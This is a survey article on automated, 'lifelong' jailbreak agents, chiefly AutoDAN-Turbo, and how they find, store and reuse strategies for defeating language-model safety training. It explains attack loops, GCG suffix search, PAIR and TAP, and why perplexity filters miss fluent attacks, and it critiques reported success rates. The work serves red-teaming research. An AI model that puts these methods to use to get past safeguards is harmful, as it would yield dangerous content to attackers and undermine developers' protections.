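# Lifelong jailbreak agents that discover and reuse attack strategies

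## From adversarial strings to reusable strategies

A lifelong jailbreak agent is a program that attacks the safety training of a large language model, describes what made one attempt work better than another, and saves the description for later attacks. Researchers have been building such programs since 2024, mostly as testing tools. The programs build on earlier automated searches for inputs that defeat a model and on hand-compiled collections of persuasive or misleading framings.

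Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Developers look for jailbreaks in their own models, a practice called red teaming, so they can repair weaknesses before release. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, observed that companies did this by hand, and that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a model will meet. This limitation has led to interest in programs that search for jailbreaks automatically.

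### The attack loop

An automated attack typically involves three language models. The attacker model receives a harmful request and writes a prompt that might get the target model to comply. The target model answers, and a scorer rates how far the answer goes towards fulfilling the request. If the rating is below a threshold, the attacker model uses the prompt, the answer and the rating to write another prompt. The loop ends when a rating reaches the threshold or the budget runs out. Researchers usually count the budget in queries, meaning calls to the target model, although this leaves out the computation used by the attacker model and the scorer.

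Such a "black-box" attack needs only the target's replies, so it works on commercial models whose owners keep the internals secret. A "white-box" attack needs the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The scorer guides the search, while an evaluator, which is a model or classifier, decides whether an attack counts as a success in the published results. If one model does both jobs, the search can end up exploiting that model's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier studies that reported success on the same metric their attack had optimised.

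### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as follows for *n* requests and at most *K* responses to each:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t\le K_i : J(q_i,y_{i,t})=1\right]$$

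Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{i,t}$ is the target's response on attempt *t*, and *J* is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bracket contributes 1 if any response to the request passed. $K_i$ is the number of responses the attack obtained for that request, which may be smaller than *K* because most attacks stop at the first success. Take five requests and a budget of three queries:

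| Request | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | not sent | not sent | 1 |
| B | failure | success | not sent | 1 |
| C | failure | failure | failure | 0 |
| D | failure | failure | success | 1 |
| E | failure | failure | failure | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3, so ASR@3 is 3/5, or 60%. The same results give an ASR@1 of 20% and an ASR@2 of 40%. Only a quarter of the attack's twelve queries succeeded, but ASR@3 does not measure success per query.

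A larger budget therefore raises the ASR without improving the attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At *p* = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety. Nguyen and colleagues concede that attacks that learn from their failures do not follow this formula, but their experiments suggest that the effect can be large in practice. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, an attack that rewrites requests had an ASR 32 percentage points higher than one that wraps them in fiction. When both were limited to five responses per request, its ASR was 50 points lower. The second set-up also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the budget alone may not explain the reversal.

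The choice of evaluator matters at least as much, and two instruments recur in this literature. HarmBench is a public benchmark whose text set has 400 harmful requests: 200 that stand alone, 100 that come with a piece of context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Except for the copyright requests, its evaluator is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained to recognise whether a model did what the request asked or clearly tried to. Malware that would not run still counts, because they wanted to separate a model's willingness from its competence. They define ASR as the percentage of test cases (finished attack prompts) that succeed, but a study can use HarmBench's requests and classifier and calculate ASR differently.

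Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know instead how useful a response would be to an attacker. Their evaluator notes whether the model refused and grades the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

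A refusal scores 0. A response with grades of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared several evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Counting every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success overstated the human score by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT grader both averaged within about 0.01 of the human score. The overstatement arises partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but produces something useless.

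Two results from Nguyen and colleagues show how much the measured ASR can depend on the grading method. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data reached a mean ASR of 96.0% across three open models by the refusal-phrase test, but 2.7% when a language model graded the responses by StrongREJECT's criteria. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English. In the other experiment, they sent 50 requests to Llama 2 7B a hundred times each without any jailbreak, and got an ASR of 100% by refusal phrases and 50% by the stricter grading. An attack that is allowed many attempts has to beat this kind of baseline before its success can be credited to its strategy.

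### Searching for a string, searching for a prompt

The first kind of automated search looks for a string of characters. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request as it stands and append a suffix to it. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for the suffix that makes the target most likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model which has started to comply will carry on. In symbols it minimises

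$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(\text{agreeing opening}\mid x)$$

where *x* is the request with its suffix. At each step the gradient of this loss indicates promising replacements for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the suffix. The algorithm tries a random batch of them, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. All this requires the weights of at least one model, and a great deal of computation: Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put it at around 256,000 queries per request. The product usually reads as gibberish.

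Such a string can be reused. Zou and colleagues designed their "universal" suffixes for this, optimising a single suffix against many requests and several open models at once. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% on Claude. But the only way to reuse a suffix is to paste it in again. It contains no idea that a person or an attacker model could adapt to a request on which it fails. GCG also keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, which leaves developers with little to fix. *AmpleGCG* (2024) generates many suffixes to address this.

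Chao and colleagues searched for readable prompts instead. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), is close to the simplest form of the loop of attacker, target and scorer. It runs thirty conversations in parallel, each with up to three attempts, so it makes at most ninety queries. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and needed an average of ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with its quarter of a million queries. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2.

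Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single chain of attempts into a tree. Their method, TAP, has the attacker model write several variations of a prompt at each step. It discards the unpromising ones before querying the target, sends the rest, and carries only the highest-scoring prompts into the next round. Against GPT-4, they reported success on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Pruning mainly reduced the number of queries, while branching contributed most to the success rate: without branching, the rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

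In PAIR and TAP, what the attacker model learns about the target stays in the record of one search, and PAIR starts each new request with an empty conversation. The search produces a prompt for one particular harmful act. That prompt may also work on other models. Of the PAIR prompts that succeeded against GPT-4, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini, though none worked on Claude 2. A different request, however, needs a new prompt. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the outputs of such methods as often specific to one behaviour. PAIR does reuse three general strategies across requests (logical appeal, appeal to authority and role-play), but Chao and colleagues wrote these into the attacker model's instructions, and running PAIR does not add new ones.

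### What a filter for odd text can catch

Strings and readable prompts also call for different defences. A cheap one against strings is to measure how surprising a text is to a language model, a quantity called perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds the tokens in a text, given the tokens before each one. A GCG suffix consists almost entirely of improbable tokens, so its perplexity is much higher than that of ordinary prose. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) blocked every prompt with a higher perplexity than any of the plainly worded harmful requests in their data. The filter stopped practically all GCG attacks on five open models, but it also blocked about one in ten harmless prompts,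 which they considered too many for a filter used alone.

Perplexity filters generally miss requests written as a short story or an appeal to expert authority, because these are ordinary prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a perplexity filter over 3,000 records from a collection of 100 fluent, or "semantic", jailbreak prompts, and it flagged none. This result is partly true by definition, since they counted a prompt as "semantic" only if its perplexity was in the range of ordinary text. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) offers a more informative comparison, which covers the output of whole attack methods. After the fifth of all prompts with the highest perplexity was removed, 213 prompts from GCG remained, compared with 1,038 from AutoDAN-Turbo, a system that works from stored strategies. Google's tests on malicious instructions hidden in emails, reported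 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), similarly found that the filter did extremely well against unreadable strings and poorly against readable attacks.

The distinction between the two is less clear than these results suggest. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of normal instructions, so a filter tuned to GCG misses some strings too. Pratap and colleagues class PAIR among the attacks that leave statistically odd text, but the measurement they cite for such text concerns GCG. Their classification is also hard to reconcile with Chao and colleagues' description of PAIR's prompts as readable.

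Safety training has a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on a constantly refreshed pool of GCG attacks, which reduced GCG's success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which attack differently.

### Strategies before automated discovery

Researchers in this field call a technique for reframing requests a strategy if it can be described in words and applied to many requests. For the first couple of years, people devised these strategies. Role-play is among the oldest. The "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022, for example, told the model to act as an assistant without ethical constraints.

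Researchers then began to compile such ideas for use in automated attacks. PAP (2024) tried 40 persuasion schemes that people had already identified, and Rainbow Teaming (2024) generated attacks from eight preset styles, such as emotional manipulation and wordplay. WildTeaming (2024) mined its tactics from real users' messages to chatbots. GPTFuzzer (2023) adapted fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many mutated inputs. It mutated seed templates, which are jailbreak prompts written by people. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that this approach needs working jailbreaks to start from.

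Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to this kind of work in *AutoDAN-Turbo*. Compiling strategies by hand is laborious and limited to what the compiler can imagine, and most such attacks use one strategy at a time, leaving combinations unexplored. The first objection seems somewhat overstated for WildTeaming, which drew on the ideas of a great many users, though it was still limited to what those users had thought of.

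### A library that grows

The idea of a library that grows as an agent works came from outside red teaming. Voyager (2023) is an agent that plays Minecraft by having a language model write short programs. It saved each successful program in a "skill library", and could later retrieve the program and build more complicated ones on top of it. RedAgent (2024) brought a similar idea to jailbreaking. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, it used abstract strategies and a memory of skills to guide attacks suited to their context. AutoDAN-Turbo is the first full example of a strategy library, which Liu and colleagues sometimes also call a "skill library". It extracts its strategies from its own attack records.

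*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) sorts jailbreak methods by what they retain for reuse. Some keep prompts, or an attacker model with altered behaviour. Rainbow Teaming and its successors keep archives of varied attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo is among the systems that keep strategies, memories or sets of tools, and a few later systems keep entire attack programs.

"Lifelong" learning is simpler here than the term suggests. A strategy-library system learns by adding to its library, whereas a language model ordinarily learns through changes to its weights. The weights of the attacker, target and scorer all stay fixed. On later requests, the attacker's instructions include descriptions of what helped in earlier attacks, chosen for their relevance to the current one.

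Because the system stores what it learns as separate text, a person can read it, delete an entry, or give the whole library to another attacker model. Researchers can also freeze the library and test for transfer, meaning whether its strategies still work on a new target model, with a new attacker model, or on new requests. The most direct way to measure how much the stored strategies contribute is to empty the library and run the same attacker model with the same number of queries.

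## How AutoDAN-Turbo builds and searches its library

AutoDAN-Turbo adds a fourth model and a search procedure to the usual loop of attacker, target and scorer. The fourth model describes why one attempt did better than another, and the search procedure picks stored descriptions for the next attempt. Liu and colleagues released the system in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

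### The four models

The scorer reads the request, the prompt and the target's answer, and rates the answer from 1 to 10 in steps of half a point. Refusals and irrelevant answers get 1, vague outlines get 2 to 5, answers with steps that might work get 5 to 8.5, and answers detailed enough to apply directly score higher. The fourth model, the summarizer, compares attempts and names the strategies.

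In the main experiments, either Google's Gemma 7B or Meta's Llama 3 70B served as both attacker and summarizer. Gemma 7B was always the scorer. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT grader served as separate evaluators.

The attacker model works from one of three sets of instructions. When the system has no strategy for it, the attacker model may try anything. When the system has found promising strategies, the attacker model receives the name, definition and an example of each, with instructions to use them. When the system has found only weak strategies, the instructions list them as approaches to avoid.

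Unlike PAIR's attacker model, AutoDAN-Turbo's apparently receives no record of its own attempts. The instructions that Liu and colleagues publish for it include only the request and the retrieved strategies. If that is all it receives, the target's last answer can influence the next prompt only by changing which strategies the system retrieves.

### Warm-up, lifelong learning and testing

The library starts empty. In the warm-up stage, the attacker model works without strategies, making 150 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests taken from Chao and colleagues' work on PAIR. The system logs the prompt, answer and score of all 7,500 attempts. The summarizer then compares pairs of attempts and writes the library's first entries.

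The lifelong learning stage uses the 400 text requests in HarmBench. The system goes through the set five times. In each pass, it makes up to 150 attempts at each request, moving on to the next request once an attempt scores at least 8.5. This allows at most 300,000 queries. From the second attempt at each request, the system retrieves strategies from the library. Whenever an attempt scores higher than the one before it, the summarizer compares the two and may add an entry to the library.

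In the test stage, Liu and colleagues freeze the library and switch off the summarizer, but otherwise run the attack as before. The main test uses the same 400 requests as the lifelong stage, so an example prompt in the library may come from an earlier successful attack on the request being tested. The separate tests on other datasets are therefore more informative about reuse.

AutoDAN-Turbo searches its library using the target's previous answer, so the first attempt at any request uses no retrieved strategy, even when the library is full. Its attack success rate on the first attempt (ASR@1) would therefore measure the attacker model alone.

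Liu and colleagues say they ran all their experiments at temperature zero, which is hard to reconcile with the warm-up. At that setting, a language model always chooses the most probable next token, and with an empty library, the attacker model's instructions don't change between attempts. It should therefore write the same prompt 150 times, leaving the summarizer no differences to describe. Presumably the attacker model ran with some randomness, or its instructions varied in a way that the paper does not describe, and anyone replicating the system would need to know which.

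### How two attempts become a strategy

Liu and colleagues define a jailbreak strategy as text that, when added, raises the score. In practice they work backwards from the scores. Take two attempts at the same request, with prompts $P_i$ and $P_j$, answers $R_i$ and $R_j$, and scores $S_i$ and $S_j$. If

$$\Delta = S_j - S_i > 0,$$

they assume that $P_j$ contains a strategy that $P_i$ lacks. During the warm-up the system draws the two attempts at random, while in the lifelong stage it compares consecutive ones.

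The summarizer receives both prompts and both answers, along with a statement that the second prompt had the stronger effect and an instruction to explain why. It returns a name for the strategy and a one-sentence definition. The system saves these with $P_j$ as an example, the gain $\Delta$, and a numerical representation of $R_i$, the answer that came before the improvement. If the first attempt scored 1 and the second 4.5, the entry has a gain of 3.5.

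Each library entry combines a description of a strategy with a full example prompt, which the attacker model is instructed to imitate. Measuring how much the descriptions contribute by themselves would require running the system without the examples.

To prevent duplicates, the summarizer also gets the names and definitions already in the library. If it recognises a stored strategy in the new pair, it can return the existing entry instead of writing another. The number of strategies in the library depends partly on how finely the summarizer divides them. For example, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) turns a human-made list of 40 persuasion techniques into 42 by splitting one of them into three. AutoDAN-Turbo's libraries grew to 73 entries with Gemma 7B as attacker and summarizer, and to 56 with the much larger Llama 3 70B. Because the two models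 may divide strategies differently, the larger library doesn't show that Gemma found more ways to attack.

Attempts that lower the score produce no entries. *ASTRA*, by another group (Liu, Chen and colleagues), instead distils reusable strategies from every interaction.

### Other reasons for a higher score

The definition of a strategy is about cause and effect, but the procedure only shows that one prompt scored higher than another. The attacker model wrote the two prompts separately instead of adding something to the weaker one, so they may differ in every sentence. A proper test would add the strategy to a prompt, change nothing else, and repeat the comparison on many requests.

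Chance alone can produce large gains. Suppose all 150 attempts at a request use the same strategy, but accidents of wording give 15 of them a score of 8 while the other 135 score 1. If the system draws two attempts in random order, the second will score 7 points higher than the first about 9% of the time. The summarizer will then explain a difference in strategy that does not exist, because it is instructed to assume there is one. Retrieval makes this worse by favouring the largest gains, which are the most likely to be partly due to luck. In the published pseudocode, the system updates the library only when the summarizer names a new strategy, so a lucky first gain would stay on record however often the strategy failed later.

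The pseudocode also accepts pairs with equal scores, although the paper's text requires the score to improve. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, two flat refusals could have produced a strategy with a gain of zero.

The scorer can also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language models used as judges become less reliable on answers to jailbreak prompts, and warns that false positives accumulate when a method samples many candidates, as AutoDAN-Turbo does. A separate evaluator protects the published success rate from such errors, but it does not remove the entries these errors add to the library.

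Even a genuine improvement may have several causes, since persuasive texts rarely use only one technique. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) counted persuasion techniques in 100 explanations that GPT-4 wrote for second-best answers to common-sense questions. Logical appeal appeared in 78 of them, storytelling in 53 and evidence-based persuasion in 46, so many explanations must have combined at least two. AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer may describe a mixture of techniques as a single strategy, but it cannot identify which of them mattered.

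An attacker can tolerate bad entries in the library, because a useless strategy only wastes a few queries. They are a bigger problem for a developer who uses the library as a list of weaknesses to fix, because some entries may not describe a real weakness.

### Checking the scorer and the summarizer

Liu and colleagues compared both models' outputs with the judgments of five human evaluators from outside the author team. For the scorer, they prepared 42 multiple-choice questions, each about one answer from a target model. The options were the scorer's rating, three other ratings within two points of it, and "Other". For the summarizer, they prepared 20 questions, each about one attack prompt. The evaluators chose among the strategy the summarizer had named, three similarly worded strategies from other prompts, and "Other".

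They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the humans and the model agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The paper gives only the kappas, but all four match whole numbers of questions if $p_e$ is 1/5, the chance of picking one option out of five:

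| Model tested | Scorer: kappa | Implied agreement | Summarizer: kappa | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 37 of 42 | 0.81 | 17 of 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.29 | 18 of 42 | 0.63 | 14 of 20 |

Gemma 7B did well in both roles, which supports the decision to use it as the scorer throughout. Llama 2 70B was a poor scorer despite having ten times as many parameters. The two summarizers differed by only three questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that agree better with humans also make better attackers, and call the relationship proportional, but comparing two models cannot establish that.

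The study leaves open the harder question of whether the summarizer can identify why one prompt beat another, which it has to do in the running system. The evaluators saw one prompt at a time and judged whether a label suited it, but a label can suit the winning prompt without being the reason it won. The ratings have a similar limitation, because the library depends on differences between scores, while the evaluators judged single scores and were shown the scorer's own rating as an option.

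A further experiment in the same appendix suggests that AutoDAN-Turbo can keep most of its success rate without measuring the exact size of each gain, at least against the two models tested. Liu and colleagues replaced the numerical ratings with a verdict on whether each answer was better than, worse than or about the same as the previous one. When retrieval found several strategies marked as improvements, the system chose among them at random. After 20 queries per request, the success rate fell from 38.8% to 34.4% against Llama 3 70B, and from 34.2% to 33.9% against Gemma 7B. Liu and colleagues also read through the verdicts and found them close to human judgement.

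### Searching by the target's answer

When an attempt fails, AutoDAN-Turbo chooses which strategy to try next by searching its library for earlier answers similar to the target's latest one, rather than for earlier requests on similar subjects. A text embedding model converts the latest answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then compares this vector with those of the stored answers $R_i$.

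The system searches by answer because each strategy's record describes a change from one answer to a better one. If the target has just given an answer like $R_i$, the strategy that improved on $R_i$ may help again. A flat refusal and a vague but cooperative answer probably call for different next steps, whatever the subject of the request. Searching by answer also lets the system reuse a strategy from one kind of request on another.

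The method likely has some weaknesses. Models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so a library may contain dozens of nearly identical refusals, and small differences between them would determine which strategies the system considers. Refusals also often mention what they are refusing, which makes the comparison depend partly on the subject of the request again.

Retrieval has two steps. The system takes the 2*k* entries whose stored answers are most similar to the latest one, and from these it keeps the *k* with the largest gains. Similarity therefore decides which strategies are eligible, and past gains decide which of those it uses. What the attacker model then reads depends on the largest gain among the *k*:

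| Largest gain on the list | Instruction to the attacker model |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Use that strategy alone |
| From 2 to 5 | Use the strategies with gains in this range, and combine or develop them |
| Below 2 | Avoid all the listed strategies and find another |
| No entries | Use any approach |

The paper does not say what happens at exactly 5; the table puts it in the middle range.

This worked example uses a library of six entries, with *k* set to 2. The target has just refused a request. All the numbers are invented, and similarities range from 0 to 1.

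| Entry | Similarity to the latest answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.90 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.62 | 7.0 |
| F | 0.40 | 5.5 |

The four most similar entries are A, B, C and D. B and C have the largest gains of the four, so they form the list. The larger gain is 3.5, in the middle range, and both strategies qualify, so the attacker model receives both and may combine them. Entry E has the largest gain in the library, but it is not among the four because it followed a different kind of answer.

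Small changes to the numbers can change the outcome. If E's similarity were 0.85, it would replace D among the four nearest, and the attacker model would receive only E because of its gain of 7. If B and C had gains of 1.5 each, the attacker model would still receive both, but with instructions to avoid them.

The fixed thresholds also work against late improvements. A strategy that once raised a score from 7.5 to 9 turned a failure into a success, but its gain is only 1.5. Unless the list contains a strategy with a larger gain, the system will tell the attacker model to avoid it. A gain above 5 is possible only from a starting score of 4.5 or lower, so the rule favours strategies that get past a refusal over those that turn a near success into a success.

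### Adding strategies by hand

A person can supply a strategy to AutoDAN-Turbo by writing it up in the library's format, with a name, a definition and an example. The attacker model then tries the strategy, which enters the library only if it works.

Liu and colleagues tested this with seven strategies from academic papers, including ciphers and mixtures of languages. They added the strategies either at the start, when the library was empty, or after 3,000 attempts had produced no new strategy. The early additions left the library with seven to nine more entries than it had without them, and the late additions left it with 12 to 14 more. Success rates also rose, and the late additions raised them more. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the existing entries, which gave the system more to combine the new strategies with. They go further on their project page, describing the system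 as drawing inspiration from outside strategies to discover new ones.

The late additions also show that the search had not covered everything human researchers already knew. The system had made 3,000 attempts without finding a new strategy, but adding seven published techniques started the library growing again.

### What "from scratch" means

According to the abstract, AutoDAN-Turbo discovers strategies "from scratch, without any human intervention or predefined scopes", such as lists of candidate strategies. Some of this is plainly true, since the library begins empty, the search needs no working jailbreak as a seed template, and nobody has to approve new entries. *JailbreakSkill*, by contrast, starts from rewriting skills that Wen and colleagues supply.

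The summarizer starts with 40 names of persuasion techniques, listed in its instructions, and may use any that fit. The names appear to come from the PAP paper, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), which drew its 40 techniques from research in psychology, sociology, marketing and other fields. The example strategy on the first page of the AutoDAN-Turbo paper combines expert endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users, and both are on the list.

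The attacker model does not receive the list directly. A name from the list can enter the library only after the summarizer uses it to label a prompt that the attacker model has written. The summarizer can also choose names that are not on the list, and some published entries have such names. But once a name is in the library, the system can pass it to the attacker model, so the claim that the system has no specified candidates is too strong.

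Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, including plenty of writing about persuasion and deception. The attacker models Gemma and Llama 3 came out in 2024, more than a year after people began posting "Do Anything Now" prompts on Reddit, so their training text may well have included jailbreaks and discussions of why they work. Without access to that text, nobody can tell whether a given strategy is original, a new combination of familiar parts or a repeat of something in the training text.

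Liu and colleagues' transfer experiments offer indirect evidence that AutoDAN-Turbo mostly draws out what the attacker model already knows. They built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B as the attacker model, then let the system continue learning with seven attacker models on seven targets. With the original attacker model, the library stayed at 21 entries on every target. With each of the other six, it grew on every target, to between 23 and 35 entries. If the summarizer changed along with the attacker model, some of this growth could be existing strategies recorded under new names.

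On this evidence, AutoDAN-Turbo finds which of the attacker model's ideas work on a target and records them without human help. This is useful for red teaming because developers need to know which familiar tricks still succeed. To show that the system invents strategies, researchers would need to compare the entries in its library with published techniques and with what the same attacker model proposes when asked directly for ideas.

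## What AutoDAN-Turbo achieved and how it fared in later tests

AutoDAN-Turbo's published success rates were far higher than those of earlier black-box attacks. In the main test, Liu and colleagues ran it and five earlier methods against eight models. With Llama 3 70B as attacker and summarizer, it succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 33.1% for the runner-up, Rainbow Teaming. The difference is 24.6 percentage points, which the abstract reports in relative terms as a 74.3% higher success rate.

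| Target model | AutoDAN-Turbo (Llama 3 70B) | AutoDAN-Turbo (Gemma 7B) | Rainbow Teaming | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.3 | 36.6 | 19.8 | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.2 | 34.6 | 24.2 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47.2 | 42.6 | 20.3 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.6 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.2 | 63.8 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4 | 63.0 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
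| Gemini Pro | 64.0 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-1106-turbo | 88.5 | 83.8 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 31.6 |
| Average | 57.7 | 56.4 | 33.1 | 26.0 | 22.8 |

The model in brackets is the attacker and summarizer. Replacing Gemma 7B with a model ten times its size added only 1.3 points on average. The highest rate was on GPT-4-1106-turbo, one of the most capable models of its time.

Liu and colleagues also compared AutoDAN-Turbo, with Gemma 7B as attacker, with all the attacks in HarmBench on 29 models, where its success rate averaged 76.2%. Some of these models had little safety training. Zephyr, for example, complied with 65.8% of the requests without any jailbreak. The result on R2D2 is more informative because Mazeika and colleagues had trained that model against GCG's strings. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.4% of requests to R2D2, compared with 5.5% for GCG.

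The attack largely failed on Anthropic's models. It succeeded on 14.5% of requests to Claude 1, 3.0% to Claude 2 and 1.6% to Claude 2.1. Sending the requests to Claude 2.1 unchanged worked slightly more often, at 2.0%, and PAIR did better than the attack on both Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

The two comparisons give different success rates for the same earlier attacks. PAIR's rate on Llama 2 70B is 6.9% in one and 14.5% in the other, while TAP's on Gemini Pro is 57.4% and 38.8%. These differences are too small to erase AutoDAN-Turbo's lead, but they make the exact size of that lead uncertain.

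### How useful the answers were

Liu and colleagues also graded the responses with StrongREJECT, which measures how specific and convincing an answer is. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 with Llama 3 70B as attacker, and Rainbow Teaming averaged 0.13. A success rate of 57.7% and an average score of 0.25 together limit how good the successful answers can have been. If *s* is the average score of the successes and *f* that of the failures, then

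$$0.25 = 0.577\,s + 0.423\,f$$

Since *f* cannot be negative, *s* is at most 0.43, assuming both evaluators judged the same responses. That corresponds to an average grade of about 2.7 out of 5, so many of the successes were probably vague or unconvincing.

Some of this gap comes from HarmBench's definition of success, which includes faulty attempts to fulfil the request. But on the responses that Souly and colleagues collected, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT grader gave nearly the same average. The search may have widened the gap here because it stops at the first answer that Gemma 7B rates 8.5 or higher, which favours answers that score well with a small model.

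Liu and colleagues take the higher StrongREJECT average as a sign that their attack draws out more harmful content. The same calculation caps the average score per success at 0.39 for Rainbow Teaming and 0.42 for TAP, close to AutoDAN-Turbo's 0.43. The higher average therefore seems to reflect more successes, with little evidence that each one was more useful.

### Growth with the number of queries

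For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues say they gave the earlier attacks the same total number of iterations. An appendix shows how success rates grew with the number of queries while AutoDAN-Turbo was building its library. Averaged over seven targets, the figures are:

| Queries per request | AutoDAN-Turbo (%) | TAP (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 15 | 20.9 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
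| 20 | 28.3 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| 25 | 36.1 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| 75 | 45.3 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| 125 | 52.5 | 22.6 | 21.4 |

At ten queries, AutoDAN-Turbo led TAP by only about three points. It gained most of its final lead after 25 queries, when the other two attacks stopped improving.

Liu and colleagues attribute this plateau to PAIR and TAP converging, while AutoDAN-Turbo keeps finding new strategies. But between 25 and 125 queries per request, neither PAIR nor TAP gained even a tenth of a point on any of the seven models. An attack that kept sampling new prompts would almost certainly have had a few more successes. The final figures for PAIR and TAP also exactly match those in the 29-model comparison for the four targets that appear in both. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks had finished their standard runs and did not use the extra queries.

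*Fair ASR* (2026), a later comparison of attacks at equal numbers of target calls, supports this suspicion. On one target, TAP's success rate rose from 60.5% with five calls to 91.5% with a hundred, so TAP evidently benefits from a larger budget. The difference of about 13 points at 25 queries is therefore a safer estimate of AutoDAN-Turbo's advantage over TAP than the 30 points at 125.

In the appendix, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate at 125 queries is identical to its rate in the main test on each of the seven models. Yet the appendix describes the stage in which the library grows, while the main test is supposed to come afterwards, with the library frozen. It is unclear whether the two sets of results come from separate experiments.

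If PAIR and TAP do stop producing new ideas, their prompts should be less varied than AutoDAN-Turbo's. Liu and colleagues measured variety only for AutoDAN-Turbo. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical in meaning, ten prompts for the same request averaged 0.67, and prompts for different requests averaged 0.33. Without the same measurement for PAIR and TAP, we can't tell from these numbers whether the library makes attacks more diverse.

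### Giving the library to other models

A stored strategy is most useful if it also works for other attackers and on other targets. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with the 21 strategies from Llama 2 7B, on 49 pairs of attacker and target. They tested each pair once with the library frozen and again after the system had added any new strategies it found.

With Llama 2 7B still as attacker and the library frozen, the success rate was 27.5% on Llama 2 7B and between 31.8% and 48.0% on the six other targets. The strategies therefore did not depend on quirks of Llama 2 7B, the model on which the system had found them. The rate was lowest on that model mainly because it is hard to jailbreak.

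The results with Gemma 7B as attacker can be compared with those from the main test, where Gemma had a library of its own with 73 entries:

| Target model | Llama 2 7B attacking, 21 strategies | Gemma 7B attacking, same 21 strategies | Gemma 7B attacking, own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.8 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 33.4 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
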